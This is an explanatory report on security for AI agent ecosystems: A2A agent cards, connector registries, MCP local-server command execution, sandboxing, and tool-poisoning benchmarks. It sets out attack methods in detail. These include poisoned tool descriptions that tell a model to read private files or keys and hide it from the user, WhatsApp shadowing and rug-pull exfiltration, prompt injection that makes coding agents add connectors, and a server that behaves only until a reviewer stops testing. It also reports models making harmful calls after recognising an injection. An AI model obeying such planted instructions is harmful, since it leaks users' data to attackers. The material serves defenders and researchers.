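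Few companies publish an agent card. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts belonging to companies that offer APIs. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card, or about 0.3%. Fifteen of those cards were at an address that A2A stopped using in July 2025, where a current client would not look. The search would miss private agents, so A2A may be more common than this suggests.

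Lane also judged that only 10 of the 65 cards had a fully valid structure, but this figure is doubtful because Lane counted the `supportedInterfaces` field as a mistake. A2A 1.0 prescribes that field, so some of the cards that failed may be up to date.

Lane values an Agent Card partly because it is "impossible to fake", as it either comes from the provider's own website or does not exist. That is nearly right about the card's origin, as long as the client already knows the correct domain and nobody has broken into the site. However, the owner can claim any skill on the card. Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) compares an Agent Card to a business card, on which anyone can print that they are a doctor.

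### False cards and agents that attract work

An attacker who wants the visa firm's customers can copy its card and change only the address to which clients send tasks. Ghumare reports that Palo Alto Networks has described this attack. The name, skills and description would all look right, and the employee's passport scan would go to the attacker. The copy still has to reach the client somehow, for example through a careless catalogue or a link in an email, because the visa firm's own website would continue to serve the genuine card. (Text in a card can also carry instructions aimed at the client's model.)

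A rogue agent doesn't need to impersonate anyone. Its operator can buy a domain, publish a valid card that offers fast visas for every country, and register it wherever clients search. The community-run A2A Registry accepts any agent with a valid card, and its stated principle is "We trust the agent card". Ghumare points out that A2A describes skills only by names, tags and examples, without fixed meanings, so the client must match tasks to agents with a model or its own routing rules. An operator who claims more skills may therefore get more tasks.

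Connector authors can compete for the model's attention in the same way. If two connectors search flights, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions, and an author can write that theirs is the most accurate and should always come first. Li and Gao cite experiments by Shi and colleagues on how hostile descriptions can bias a model's choice of tool. This is hard to distinguish from advertising. The official registry's policy treats a server as spam if its description is full of marketing copy and its code does something unrelated, but it allows a boastful description of a working flight search.

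The danger grows when the agent does the searching. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), distinguishes discovery before a task, such as reading a configuration file, from discovery during a task, when the agent looks for help as it needs it. Before a task, a person has a chance to notice an odd domain name, but during one, the model may read a stranger's claims and send that stranger a passport scan within seconds, unless the host requires approval for new contacts.

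### What a signature on a card proves

A digital signature lets a client detect whether someone has altered an agent card. Version 0.3 of A2A introduced signatures, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them.

1. The visa firm takes its card, leaves out the signatures field and certain fields that hold only default values, and arranges the rest in a standard order. The same card then always produces the same text.
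2. It signs that text with a private key and attaches the signature, with an identifier for the key and, if it wishes, a web address where clients can find the matching public key.
3. The client prepares the card it received in the same way and checks the signature against the public key.

The signature covers everything in the prepared text, including the firm's name, the skills and the addresses for tasks. If an attacker copies the card and changes an address, the signature check fails.

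A2A 1.0 does not require any of this. The A2A Protocol specification says that cards "MAY" carry signatures and that clients "SHOULD" verify at least one before trusting a card, so signing is optional and verification is only recommended. An attacker can delete the signature from a copied card, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will accept the copy.

The attacker can also sign the altered card with a new key and give an address where the client can fetch that key. The signature will then pass verification even though the card is false. The specification allows a better method, in which the client keeps its own store of keys for the providers it knows. Ghumare likewise notes that a valid signature shows the card is intact, but the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to whoever holds the key. Ghumare still recommends verification above any other single security measure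 for A2A, and the Python and JavaScript development kits already include the functions for it.

### Identities within one company

A company that runs its own agents can check more than an outsider can, because it controls the machines. Red Hat, a business software company, is developing a system for agents on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers. The system gives each running program a certificate, known as a workload identity, based on where it runs and under which account. The agent's card carries a signature made with that certificate. If a program under any other account publishes a convincing copy of the payment agent's card, the signature will show the wrong identity.

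The operator can log a mismatch and carry on, or mark the card as untrusted and cut the program off from the network. Red Hat acknowledges that if an attacker alters the card before the company deploys the agent, the genuine program will sign the altered card. It is exploring a second signature, made when the company builds the software, to prevent this. All this is still in development and not yet a supported product. It would also do little for the travel company's dealings with the visa firm unless the two companies agreed to recognise each other's certificates.

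### Proposals for naming agents

Several groups want to make discovery across companies more orderly. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* divides the job into stages. A client would look up a short DNS record, such as the one in the AID proposal, to find where a company's agent is and which protocol it uses. A card or registry entry would then describe the agent, and separate checks would establish trust.

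specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft for a single file in which a domain lists all its MCP servers and A2A agents, so that a client who knows the domain need not search a marketplace. IETF's *SD Agent* would let an agent prove selected facts from its card without revealing the rest. A newer draft has already replaced it, and neither that text nor the draft on agent discovery is an internet standard.

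These proposals would help most with misdirection, because a client that starts from the visa firm's known domain could find the right agent without trusting a catalogue. They would help less with an unknown firm, since a swindler can also publish a correct DNS record.

### Open and curated registries

The maintainers of the official registry have chosen to keep it open and leave stricter moderation to others. This is reasonable because an open registry lets an unknown developer publish a useful connector the same day and gives every marketplace the same record of who owns which name. A central reviewer would slow publication and might favour large companies with well-known products. The maintainers also acknowledge that their capacity is limited, and an "approved" badge given after a hurried review could do more harm than a plain warning.

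One argument for curation is that most people will not read a moderation policy or compare publishers, and they reasonably treat a catalogue listing as a mild recommendation. ClawHub shows the risk of letting anyone publish to a popular marketplace and screening later. A curator can check an add-on once for everyone, and can refuse one whose purpose looks suspicious even if its code is clean.

The two can work together, with an open registry recording names and people choosing from curated lists. The official registry was designed with this arrangement in mind. The weakness is that a marketplace can copy the open list, add a search box and call itself a catalogue, and its users cannot easily see that nobody has checked the entries.

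A company can avoid depending on such a marketplace by keeping a private allowlist, which names the only connectors and agents its staff may use. The MCP project publishes a standard interface that private registries can adopt so existing hosts can read them. The company has to find or build its own registry software, because the project does not support running the official registry's code in-house. It also has to answer requests for new connectors quickly, or employees will look for ways around the list.

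### Choosing the flight-search connector

The employee found the flight-search connector through a search, which is how people come across look-alikes. Starting with a known supplier would be safer. If the company already books through a travel agency, someone can find the connector's exact name on the agency's website. In the official registry, that name should begin with the parts of the agency's domain in reverse order.

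In this case the author is a stranger. If the entry's name begins with `io.github`, the company knows which GitHub account published it but very little about the person behind the account. It is still worth taking a few minutes to check that the marketplace listing, the official entry and the package page all lead to the same account, without passing through an old account name, and that the official entry is not marked as deleted. If the page asks for an extra download before the connector will work, the employee should stop and ask for help.

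Passing the check confirms only that a connector is the one the employee meant to choose. For an assistant that can also read company email, the agency's connector is the better choice even if it covers fewer airlines, because the company has a contract with the agency and someone to call if there is a problem. If only the stranger's connector meets the company's needs, the company should treat it as unreviewed code from an unknown source and add it to the allowlist only after examining it properly.

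### Choosing the visa agent

The visa agent is easier to identify, because the company chose the firm before it chose the agent. An administrator can take the firm's domain from the signed contract, fetch the agent's card from the fixed address on that domain, and enter it in the assistant's configuration. The assistant then doesn't need to search for "Indian visa" in a public directory, where a rogue agent could be listed.

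The administrator should check that the card's task addresses belong to the visa firm or to a hosting company that the firm confirms it uses. If the card is signed, the firm can supply its public key through the contact named in the contract, and the assistant can reject any later card not signed with that key. If the card is unsigned, the company is relying on the security of the firm's website, which may be acceptable for a question about opening hours but is weak protection for passport scans. The company could reasonably require signed cards in the contract, since the signing tools are free.

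The card may also state that the agent handles business visas for India, which no signature can confirm. The company would have to check this as it would with any other supplier, by asking for references or starting with a non-urgent application.

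## Installing and starting a connector

Installing the remote mailbox connector means entering a web address and logging in. The expenses-file connector is local, so the assistant has to start a program on the employee's laptop. That program can do harm before the model calls any tools.

### What the host runs

A host identifies a local connector from an entry in a configuration file. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a connector that lets Claude Desktop work with files. Its entry contains a label, a command and a list of arguments. The command is `npx`, which fetches a JavaScript package from npm if necessary and runs it. The arguments name the package, approve its installation in advance, and list the folders the connector may use.

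When the host starts the connector, three things happen:

1. The host passes the command and its arguments to the operating system.
2. The operating system runs the program with the rights of the user's account.
3. The client sends the program an MCP message and waits for a valid reply.

The host does not check that the program is an MCP server until step 3. If it is something else, the user sees an error message, but the program has already run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* demonstrates this with MCP's official SDKs, which start whatever command they receive.

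The list of folders in the example also protects less than it seems to, because only the connector's own code enforces it.

### Who writes the entry

This is normal if the user writes the entry, much like double-clicking an installer. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, points out that Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, has run commands from similar files since about 2015. Git, npm and Visual Studio Code have comparable features.

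The danger comes when somebody else can write the entry and the host still runs it with the user's rights. This can happen in several ways:

- **A web form.** Some applications for building agents run on a shared server and have a settings page for adding connectors. If the page accepts a command, anyone who can reach it can run programs on that server.
- **A project file.** Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read connector entries from a file inside a software project. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project also gets the stranger's commands, and then depends on the host to ask before running them.
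- **A model.** Coding agents can edit files, including their own configuration. A hidden instruction on a web page can lead the model to add an entry, which the host then runs as a program.

Hirschberg considers the last of these the new part of the problem. Older tools run commands from files on the assumption that a person has looked at them first, but an agent can now write those files in response to text from a stranger.

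### OX Security's four routes

In April 2026, the security company OX Security published an investigation of products that start local connectors. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the attacks into four routes.

| Route | What the attacker does | Products named |
|---|---|---|
| Open settings | Enters a command where the application expects a connector | LangFlow, GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat |
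| Filter bypass | Hides a forbidden command in the arguments of a permitted one | Upsonic, Flowise |
| Prompt injection | Plants text that leads a coding agent to add a connector | Windsurf; with at least one click by the user, also Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot |
| Hidden option | Requests a local connector from an application whose settings page offers only remote ones | DocsGPT, Letta |

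(OX's shorter overview replaces the last route with its registry test, in which the attacker has to persuade someone to install a bad connector.)

The risk varies within the first group. LiteLLM, LangBot and Bisheng require a login, but anyone can register for Bisheng. LangFlow, which IBM owns, gives a session token to any visitor. Its developers meant it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet.

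In the Letta case, the researchers logged in to the company's live service, intercepted the request that tests a new remote connector, and changed the connector's type to local. Letta's production servers then ran the researchers' command. Letta has since fixed its own website.

The Windsurf attack starts when a user copies an innocent-looking prompt from a web page. When Windsurf fetches the page, the site sends it different content with a hidden instruction. Windsurf then adds a connector to its configuration and starts it, with no further action by the user. OX Security's overview also lists Cursor under attacks that need no click, but according to the advisory, only the Windsurf attack worked without one.

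### The 7,000 servers and 200,000 instances

OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to developers. These led to at least ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws). This is strong evidence that the mistake is widespread, but the larger numbers in OX's headline are much less certain.

The figure of 7,000 comes from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival way of running agents, gives the exact count as 7,374. The same post describes the 200,000 only as an estimate. That would mean about 27 vulnerable instances for each one that OX found:

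200,000 ÷ 7,374 ≈ 27

OX's overview does not explain how the company arrived at the estimate. Shodan cannot scan inside company networks, so there are surely more instances than it lists, but the total could be far above or below 200,000.

The word "servers" is also confusing here. Smimite, who audited an MCP server in response to the report, points out that the finding concerns MCP clients that accept untrusted start-up commands. The machines at risk run applications that start connectors, such as LangFlow. A program that only offers tools is not vulnerable in this way. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April, but these are programs that offer tools, so the count cannot confirm OX's estimate.

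OX's third headline number, 150 million downloads, is roughly the sum of three figures in the flyingpenguin post: 73 million for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. The last two depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice.

### The case for changing the SDKs

OX argues that the official SDKs make this mistake easy. The function that starts a connector accepts any command without warning, so a developer can connect it to a web form without realising that anyone using the form can then run commands on the server. Fourteen named products were vulnerable, and it is reasonable to blame the function when so many teams misuse it. "Developers are not security engineers," the researchers say in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. They argue that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected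 to discover the problem, while one change to the SDKs would reach them all.

OX proposed to Anthropic that the SDKs start only commands on an allowlist, or only connectors declared beforehand in a fixed manifest. The SDKs could also make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before passing in commands that vary. OX wanted marketplaces to require a security manifest signed by an identified developer, and SecurityWeek adds built-in sandboxing to the list of proposals.

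### The case for leaving them alone

Anthropic declined, and most of what the public knows about its reasons comes through OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record. The flyingpenguin post quotes a longer reply to OX, in which Anthropic calls running a command an explicit part of how these connectors work and adds, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

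ITPro quotes another reply, in which Anthropic rejects the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". This is a fair answer for a coding agent that asks before editing its configuration, but not for LangFlow, where a stranger fills in a form and nobody asks the owner for permission. After OX's first report, Anthropic revised its security policy to recommend caution with STDIO connectors.

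Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*), a month before OX contacted the company. The MCP project takes a similar position. Its *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". Whoever deploys a connector with reduced rights has to enforce the limits.

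The best technical argument for this position is that the transport exists to start whatever program the user wants, including a script written that morning. Only the application, not the SDK, has the information to distinguish a command from the laptop's owner from one sent through a stranger's web form. According to VentureBeat's summary, Anthropic's strongest counter-argument is that a filter would either break the transport or move the harmful command one layer down.

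Hirschberg agrees and compares MCP with Git, which runs scripts from a special folder by design. Nobody calls the folder a vulnerability, but a 2024 flaw that let a downloaded project write into it was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Hirschberg also ranks MCP in the middle of comparable tools, because Claude Desktop and Cursor require users to approve each connector and restart the application. The ranking is less convincing for the web applications on OX's list, which have no such step, or for Windsurf, which started the new connector immediately.

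### What each remedy would prevent

An allowlist would stop an attacker from naming an arbitrary program, but not from misusing a permitted one. Flowise, for example, allowed only a few commands and removed special characters, but OX got past this in one step because one of the permitted launchers can run other commands. OX cites this as proof that developers cannot solve the problem on their own. It is equally good evidence against OX's own allowlist, because many connectors need those same launchers, so an official list would probably include them.

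A small library called llmist includes such a list. It rejects commands that contain spaces or special characters, and a developer can override it for a trusted program. Its *MCP Security* calls the list "a necessary mitigation, not a sufficient one" and warns that llmist does not sandbox the program it starts. Checking the command string would not have been enough to protect Flowise either, because OX put the harmful part in the arguments.

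A fixed manifest would be stronger. If the administrator writes out each complete command, including its arguments, and users can only pick from the list, attackers can no longer use open settings, filter bypasses or hidden options. Prompt injection remains possible if the agent can edit the manifest. A manifest also doesn't protect against a malicious package that the administrator listed in good faith, and it would annoy developers who often start slightly different commands.

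The "dangerous mode" setting would prevent the fewest attacks, since a developer who wants the feature can switch it on. It would still be worth having because it takes one line of code, makes the risk hard to overlook, and gives reviewers something to search for. OX's claim that a change to the SDKs would have "instantly protected" millions of users is too strong, but Anthropic's argument against filtering commands is a weak argument against a warning.

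The project has adopted one safeguard for hosts. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a bad command and that an attacker can make one look legitimate. An employee installing the expenses connector could check the package name against a colleague's recommendation, but could not tell from the command what the package will do.

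### A testing tool that any web page could reach

The MCP Inspector is an official tool that developers use to test their connectors. It has a browser page and a proxy, a helper program that starts the connector being tested. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it requests.

*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how an attacker can take over a developer's machine without being on the same network. If the developer visits a malicious web page while the Inspector is running, a script on the page sends a request to the Inspector's proxy, using a network address that browsers failed to block. The proxy then runs the command in the request. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

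Outsiders can reach a program that listens only on a developer's own machine, because the browser on that machine runs code from every site the developer visits. Many developers assume such a program is safe. The fix makes the proxy require a secret token, which it creates for each session, and reject requests from unfamiliar websites.

Anthropic first heard of the problem on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported it independently on 18 April. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), which credits a researcher at the security company Tenable, dates the public advisory to 13 June. OX counts this flaw as another example of its central complaint, but here Anthropic accepted the report and fixed the tool. That is consistent with Anthropic's view that applications must control who can supply a command, since the Inspector was an application that had failed to do so.

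### Containing a local connector

Even if the company chooses the command carefully, it needs a sandbox to limit what the connector does once it is running. A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces whatever the connector's code tries to do. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that hosts start local connectors in a sandbox with few rights by default.

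| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Reading the employee's private files and saved passwords | Network access, and files open to every account | Setting up the account and sharing the right files with it |
| Container (an isolated environment with its own view of the disk) | Reaching any folder the administrator has not shared | Escape through a flaw in the operating system, which the container shares | Installing container software and keeping it updated |
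| System-call filter (limits on what a program can ask of the operating system) | Unusual operations, including many used to escape a container | Harm through permitted operations, such as overwriting a shared file | Testing, because a strict filter can break the connector |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Sending data out directly, or downloading more malware | Passing data to the model, which may send it through another tool | Keeping a list of addresses for connectors that need the internet |
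| Remote connector instead of local | Running the author's code on the laptop | The operator's access to everything the assistant sends | Giving the data to another company |

These measures work best together, because a container with full internet access can still upload every file in its shared folder, and blocking internet access doesn't stop a connector from deleting the employee's documents. The NSA recommends operating-system controls such as AppContainers on Windows and seccomp or AppArmor on Linux, together with a proxy that filters outgoing connections. Neither the NSA nor the MCP project reports tests of how well these controls contain malicious connectors, so the case for them is based on long experience with other software.

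Several companies told OX that their products already run commands inside a sandbox. OX agreed that this protects other users' data, but pointed out that an intruder could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or hide where internet traffic comes from. Limits on processor time and outbound connections would make both much less useful to an intruder.

The NSA favors local connectors for private data, while *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, from Archestra, a company that sells MCP software, favors remote ones whenever several users share a server. Both positions are sensible. STDIO can't tell users apart, so it suits a program that serves one person on one laptop, as in the expenses file example.

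### Settings for the expenses-file connector

The expenses connector only needs to read and edit one spreadsheet, so the administrator can set the sandbox to block access to the internet and the rest of the laptop.

1. **Install it away from company data.** The administrator builds a container image with one exact version of the connector, on a machine that holds nothing sensitive. npm packages can run their own scripts during installation, and the Shai-Hulud worm used this to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025. This step needs the internet, but later ones do not.
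2. **Share one folder.** The spreadsheet goes into a folder of its own, and the container can write only there. Sharing the single file may not work, because many programs save a spreadsheet by writing a new copy and replacing the old one.
3. **Turn the network off.** The assistant can still reach the connector, because STDIO messages do not travel over a network. If the connector needs exchange rates, the administrator can allow that one address through a filtering proxy.
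4. **Withhold the assistant's secrets.** A program normally inherits environment variables, which are settings from the program that started it and often include access keys. The administrator should pass on only what the connector needs. ExMCP, a library for building MCP software, already does this by default.
5. **Reduce its rights.** Inside the container, the connector runs under an ordinary account with the standard system-call filter and limits on memory and processor time. It must have no access to the controls of the container software, or it could start a second container with the whole disk shared.
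6. **Protect the configuration.** The entry contains the full command for starting this container. It belongs in a file that only administrators can change, and the assistant should ignore entries from anywhere else. Otherwise an injected instruction could add a second connector with no sandbox at all.

Before using real data, the administrator should run a small test program in the same container. The program should try to open a document outside the shared folder and to contact a website. If either attempt succeeds, one of the settings is wrong.

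A malicious connector could still falsify the expenses, because it must be able to edit them, so the company should keep earlier versions of the spreadsheet. It could also return text that leads the model to email the figures to someone. The sandbox would not stop that, because the mailbox connector would send the message.

The local version of the flight-search connector would need different settings. It doesn't need the employee's files, so the administrator can give it no access to any folder. It does need the internet, but a proxy can limit it to the address of its flight-data supplier. If the connector's author cannot say which addresses it uses, the company should not install it.

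## Checking what a tool says about itself and whether it changes

A sandbox limits what a connector's code can do on the laptop, but it doesn't restrict the text the connector gives the model. The model can act on that text with every other tool it has. Someone therefore has to check the tool definitions (names, descriptions and schemas) before approving a connector and keep checking them afterward, because whoever runs the connector can change them.

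### How a poisoned description works

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published example connectors with poisoned descriptions. The programmer Simon Willison explains one of them, a tool called `add` that adds two numbers:

1. The host loads the tool list, and the description of `add` enters the model's context. It contains an instruction to read a private file first, copy the contents into an extra text field called `sidenote`, and avoid mentioning this to the user.
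2. The user asks for the sum of two numbers.
3. The model reads the file with whatever file tool it has.
4. The model calls `add` with the two numbers and the contents of the file.
5. The server sends the contents to the attacker and returns the correct sum.

The user gets the right answer and has little reason to look further. Most users never see the tool's description, because hosts pass it to the model and show them only the tool's name or a short summary.

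A poisoned tool can also cause harm without being called. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool presented as a security check. Its description contains a rule that the model must read the user's private login key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the model reads the key with a trusted file tool. The "security check" never runs, so a permission system that watches for calls to the new connector detects nothing.

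Wang and colleagues found that effective malicious descriptions have three parts: a trigger (before any file operation), an action (read the key) and a plausible reason (to verify permissions). The reason matters because it makes the instruction resemble those in legitimate descriptions.

### Descriptions, schemas and results

A connector's author can put hostile text in three places. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) matches these places to stages of the model's work.

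| Place | When the model relies on it | How the flight-search connector could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Planning which tools to use | A rule that every search must begin with a look at the expenses file |
| Schema, which can explain each argument | Filling in the arguments | A "notes" argument whose explanation asks for the traveller's passport number |
| Result | Deciding what to do next | A fare with an instruction in its conditions |

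The employee could in principle read the description and schema before installing the connector, but the connector produces results only when it runs. Those results differ every time, so nobody can approve them in advance.

### Tool shadowing and the WhatsApp demonstration

In tool shadowing, a description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tools. One of the Invariant examples targets a `send_email` tool on a trusted server and diverts every email to the attacker. The host still sends the call to the trusted server, but with the attacker as the recipient, whereas in the Cursor name collision the host sent a correct call to the wrong server.

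Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that combines shadowing with changing a tool's description after the user has approved it. The researchers connected Cursor to whatsapp-mcp, a trusted connector that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that the attacker controlled.

1. The attacker's server offered one tool, which returned a random fact of the day. Its description was harmless, and the user approved it.
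2. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description for the same tool. Hosts did not notify users about such changes, so nobody had to approve it again.
3. The new description was about WhatsApp. It claimed that messages now had to go through a proxy number, with a copy of the recent chats as proof of identity, and that the system would crash otherwise.
4. The user asked the assistant to send a message. The model replaced the recipient's number with the attacker's and added the chats to the text.
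5. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call. The box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word message, "Hi". The chats came after a long run of spaces, out of sight unless the user scrolled to the right.
6. The user confirmed, and whatsapp-mcp sent the message.

The attack did not require a call to the fact-of-the-day tool. WhatsApp's encryption worked as usual but did not help, because the message was addressed to the attacker. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped either, because the server only had to supply a description. The server could also have shown the harmful description only to a few chosen users, or only for a single afternoon, which would make the attack very hard to trace.

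Invariant says the attack can take the user's entire chat history, but only if that history is in the model's context. The attacker used the description to ask for the result of an earlier request to list the chats, so the attack could take only what the model had already loaded. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible in a popular host, which is alarming, but without a success rate it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

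In a second experiment, the attacker had no server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the assistant listed the user's chats, the message entered the context as part of a tool result, and the model leaked the user's contacts. The text from the first experiment failed here until the researchers disguised its opening as the end of a data record.

Invariant Labs suggests that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context. Wang and colleagues suspect the reverse, because a result is the latest thing in the context when the model decides what to do. They put attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of poisoned results, into tool descriptions. These texts succeeded 0.1% of the time against one model, compared with 41.8% for texts the team had written as descriptions.

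Both experiments may simply show that attack text works best in the place its author wrote it for. If so, a host that resists poisoned descriptions may still be vulnerable to poisoned results, and a tester has to try both.

### The first large benchmark

MCPTox was the first systematic measurement of tool poisoning on real servers. Wang and colleagues used language models to write poisoned tools for 45 live servers, which had 353 genuine tools in total. People then checked and corrected the results, leaving 1,348 test cases. In each case, the model being tested received the server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request. The attack counted as successful if the model generated a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the harmful action.

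Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average at 34.3%. Almost no model recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

The most effective attacks changed one argument of a call that the user wanted, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for the poisoned tool's advertised function, and 26.7% when the poisoned tool posed as a background process. Wang and colleagues think a changed argument is harder for a model to detect because the user requested the call itself.

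The benchmark counts the calls a model intends to make, so it does not show that any data would have left the machine. But it also counts an attack as failed if the model calls the poisoned tool itself, an outcome that might satisfy a real attacker. This happened in 18.9% of the failed attacks.

The most discussed finding was that more capable models were often more vulnerable, supposedly because they follow instructions better. The evidence is mixed. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning step, and turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every size tested. The effect of model size was less clear. With reasoning on, the rates for the models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, respectively.

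### Results on the models of 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli conducted a different kind of test in July 2026, in which the tools actually ran. Each agent had a folder containing a planted secret, a genuine server with file and web tools, and a malicious server. A separate web server recorded anything that reached the "attacker". The researchers combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of building an agent. Eleven of these used frameworks (code libraries for building agents), and the other used OpenAI's programming interface directly.

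Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks, but success covers several outcomes:

- in 255 runs, the secret reached the attacker's web server
- in 487 runs, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret
- in 1,371 runs, the agent made a harmful call but the web server received nothing

The secret therefore demonstrably leaked in 255 of 9,215 runs, or 2.8%. This figure understates the danger because more than a thousand of the calls in the last group went to tools on the malicious server, which only recorded them. A real attacker could have read whatever the model put in those calls.

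The choice of model made an enormous difference.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's stronger models clearly resist better. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description, whereas no model in MCPTox had refused even 3% of the time. But Mistral's newer large model did twice as badly as its predecessor, so general ability doesn't seem to produce resistance by itself. Shaikh and Montaruli think the differences most likely come from how much each company invests in training its models to resist, although they could not observe that training.

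DeepSeek-R1's results are a reason not to read such tables too closely. It has one of the best scores here but had one of the worst in MCPTox, 70.9%. The model served under that name may have changed, but much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without poisoning, so a model that is bad at using tools could look safer than it is.

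The best scores may also overstate how well the models resist attack, because all 45 scenarios build on published techniques and the newest models may have been trained on similar texts. Even if the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 really were 1.5%, a poisoned connector with 1,000 users, each giving it one opportunity, would succeed against about 15 of them.

Recognising an attack does not always prevent it either. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Across all models, success also depended heavily on how the instructions were written. Instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance requirement, succeeded 66% of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts.

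Some attacks don't depend on fooling the model with words. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, a related system through which web pages offer tools to agents, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. With the newer models, attacks that relied on a persuasive description were 13 to 18 percentage points less successful in three test conditions and equally successful in two others. Attacks on the way WebMCP registers tools still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time in two conditions. A model's improved ability to judge descriptions is little help when the system presents the attacker's tool as the right one for the job.

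### Rug pulls and postmark-mcp

A check before installation cannot detect a rug pull, in which the connector's author adds something harmful later. The rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration changed the tool's description. The one in postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use, changed the code.

Postmark, a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets, offers its own connector on GitHub. In September 2025 someone copied the code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Postmark was not involved, and the name was free because the company had not published its connector on npm.

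The early versions worked properly, but from version 1.0.16, an extra line blind-copied every email to the developer's address. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code, and the public record of malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), names the same version. The developer deleted the package after Koi, which had discovered the backdoor, asked for an explanation, but copies already installed kept working.

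Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, so the developer released fifteen harmless versions in about two days. This looks more like an impersonation with a short delay than Koi's account of a tool that developers had come to trust. Koi warns that a connector can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, which can happen but did not happen here.

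The scale is also uncertain. Koi starts from 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that 20% led to active use, and guesses again that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 20% = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi calls its estimate of 300 affected organisations a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads, some of which were probably automated, so the number of organisations that lost emails could be far lower.

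The printed code shows that the connector passed the blind-copy address to Postmark's own service along with the rest of the email, and Postmark delivered both copies. A sandbox that allowed the connector to contact only Postmark would not have stopped the blind copy.

### Waiting until the reviewer has gone

In a more recent case, a server changed its tool descriptions while people were using it. In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began to supply different definitions, with instructions to look for login keys and cloud passwords and to hide the search from the user.

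A reviewer who read the tool list and tried each tool once would have made two calls and seen nothing wrong. An automated test could easily stop after those two calls too.

The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. In 74 minutes, one account submitted 23 proposals, most of which would have added the server to a project's configuration. No project had accepted a proposal when Fogel checked, and Fogel reports no victims. The campaign is evidence that someone has tried this technique outside a laboratory, but it doesn't yet show that the technique has worked there.

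### Showing people the full description

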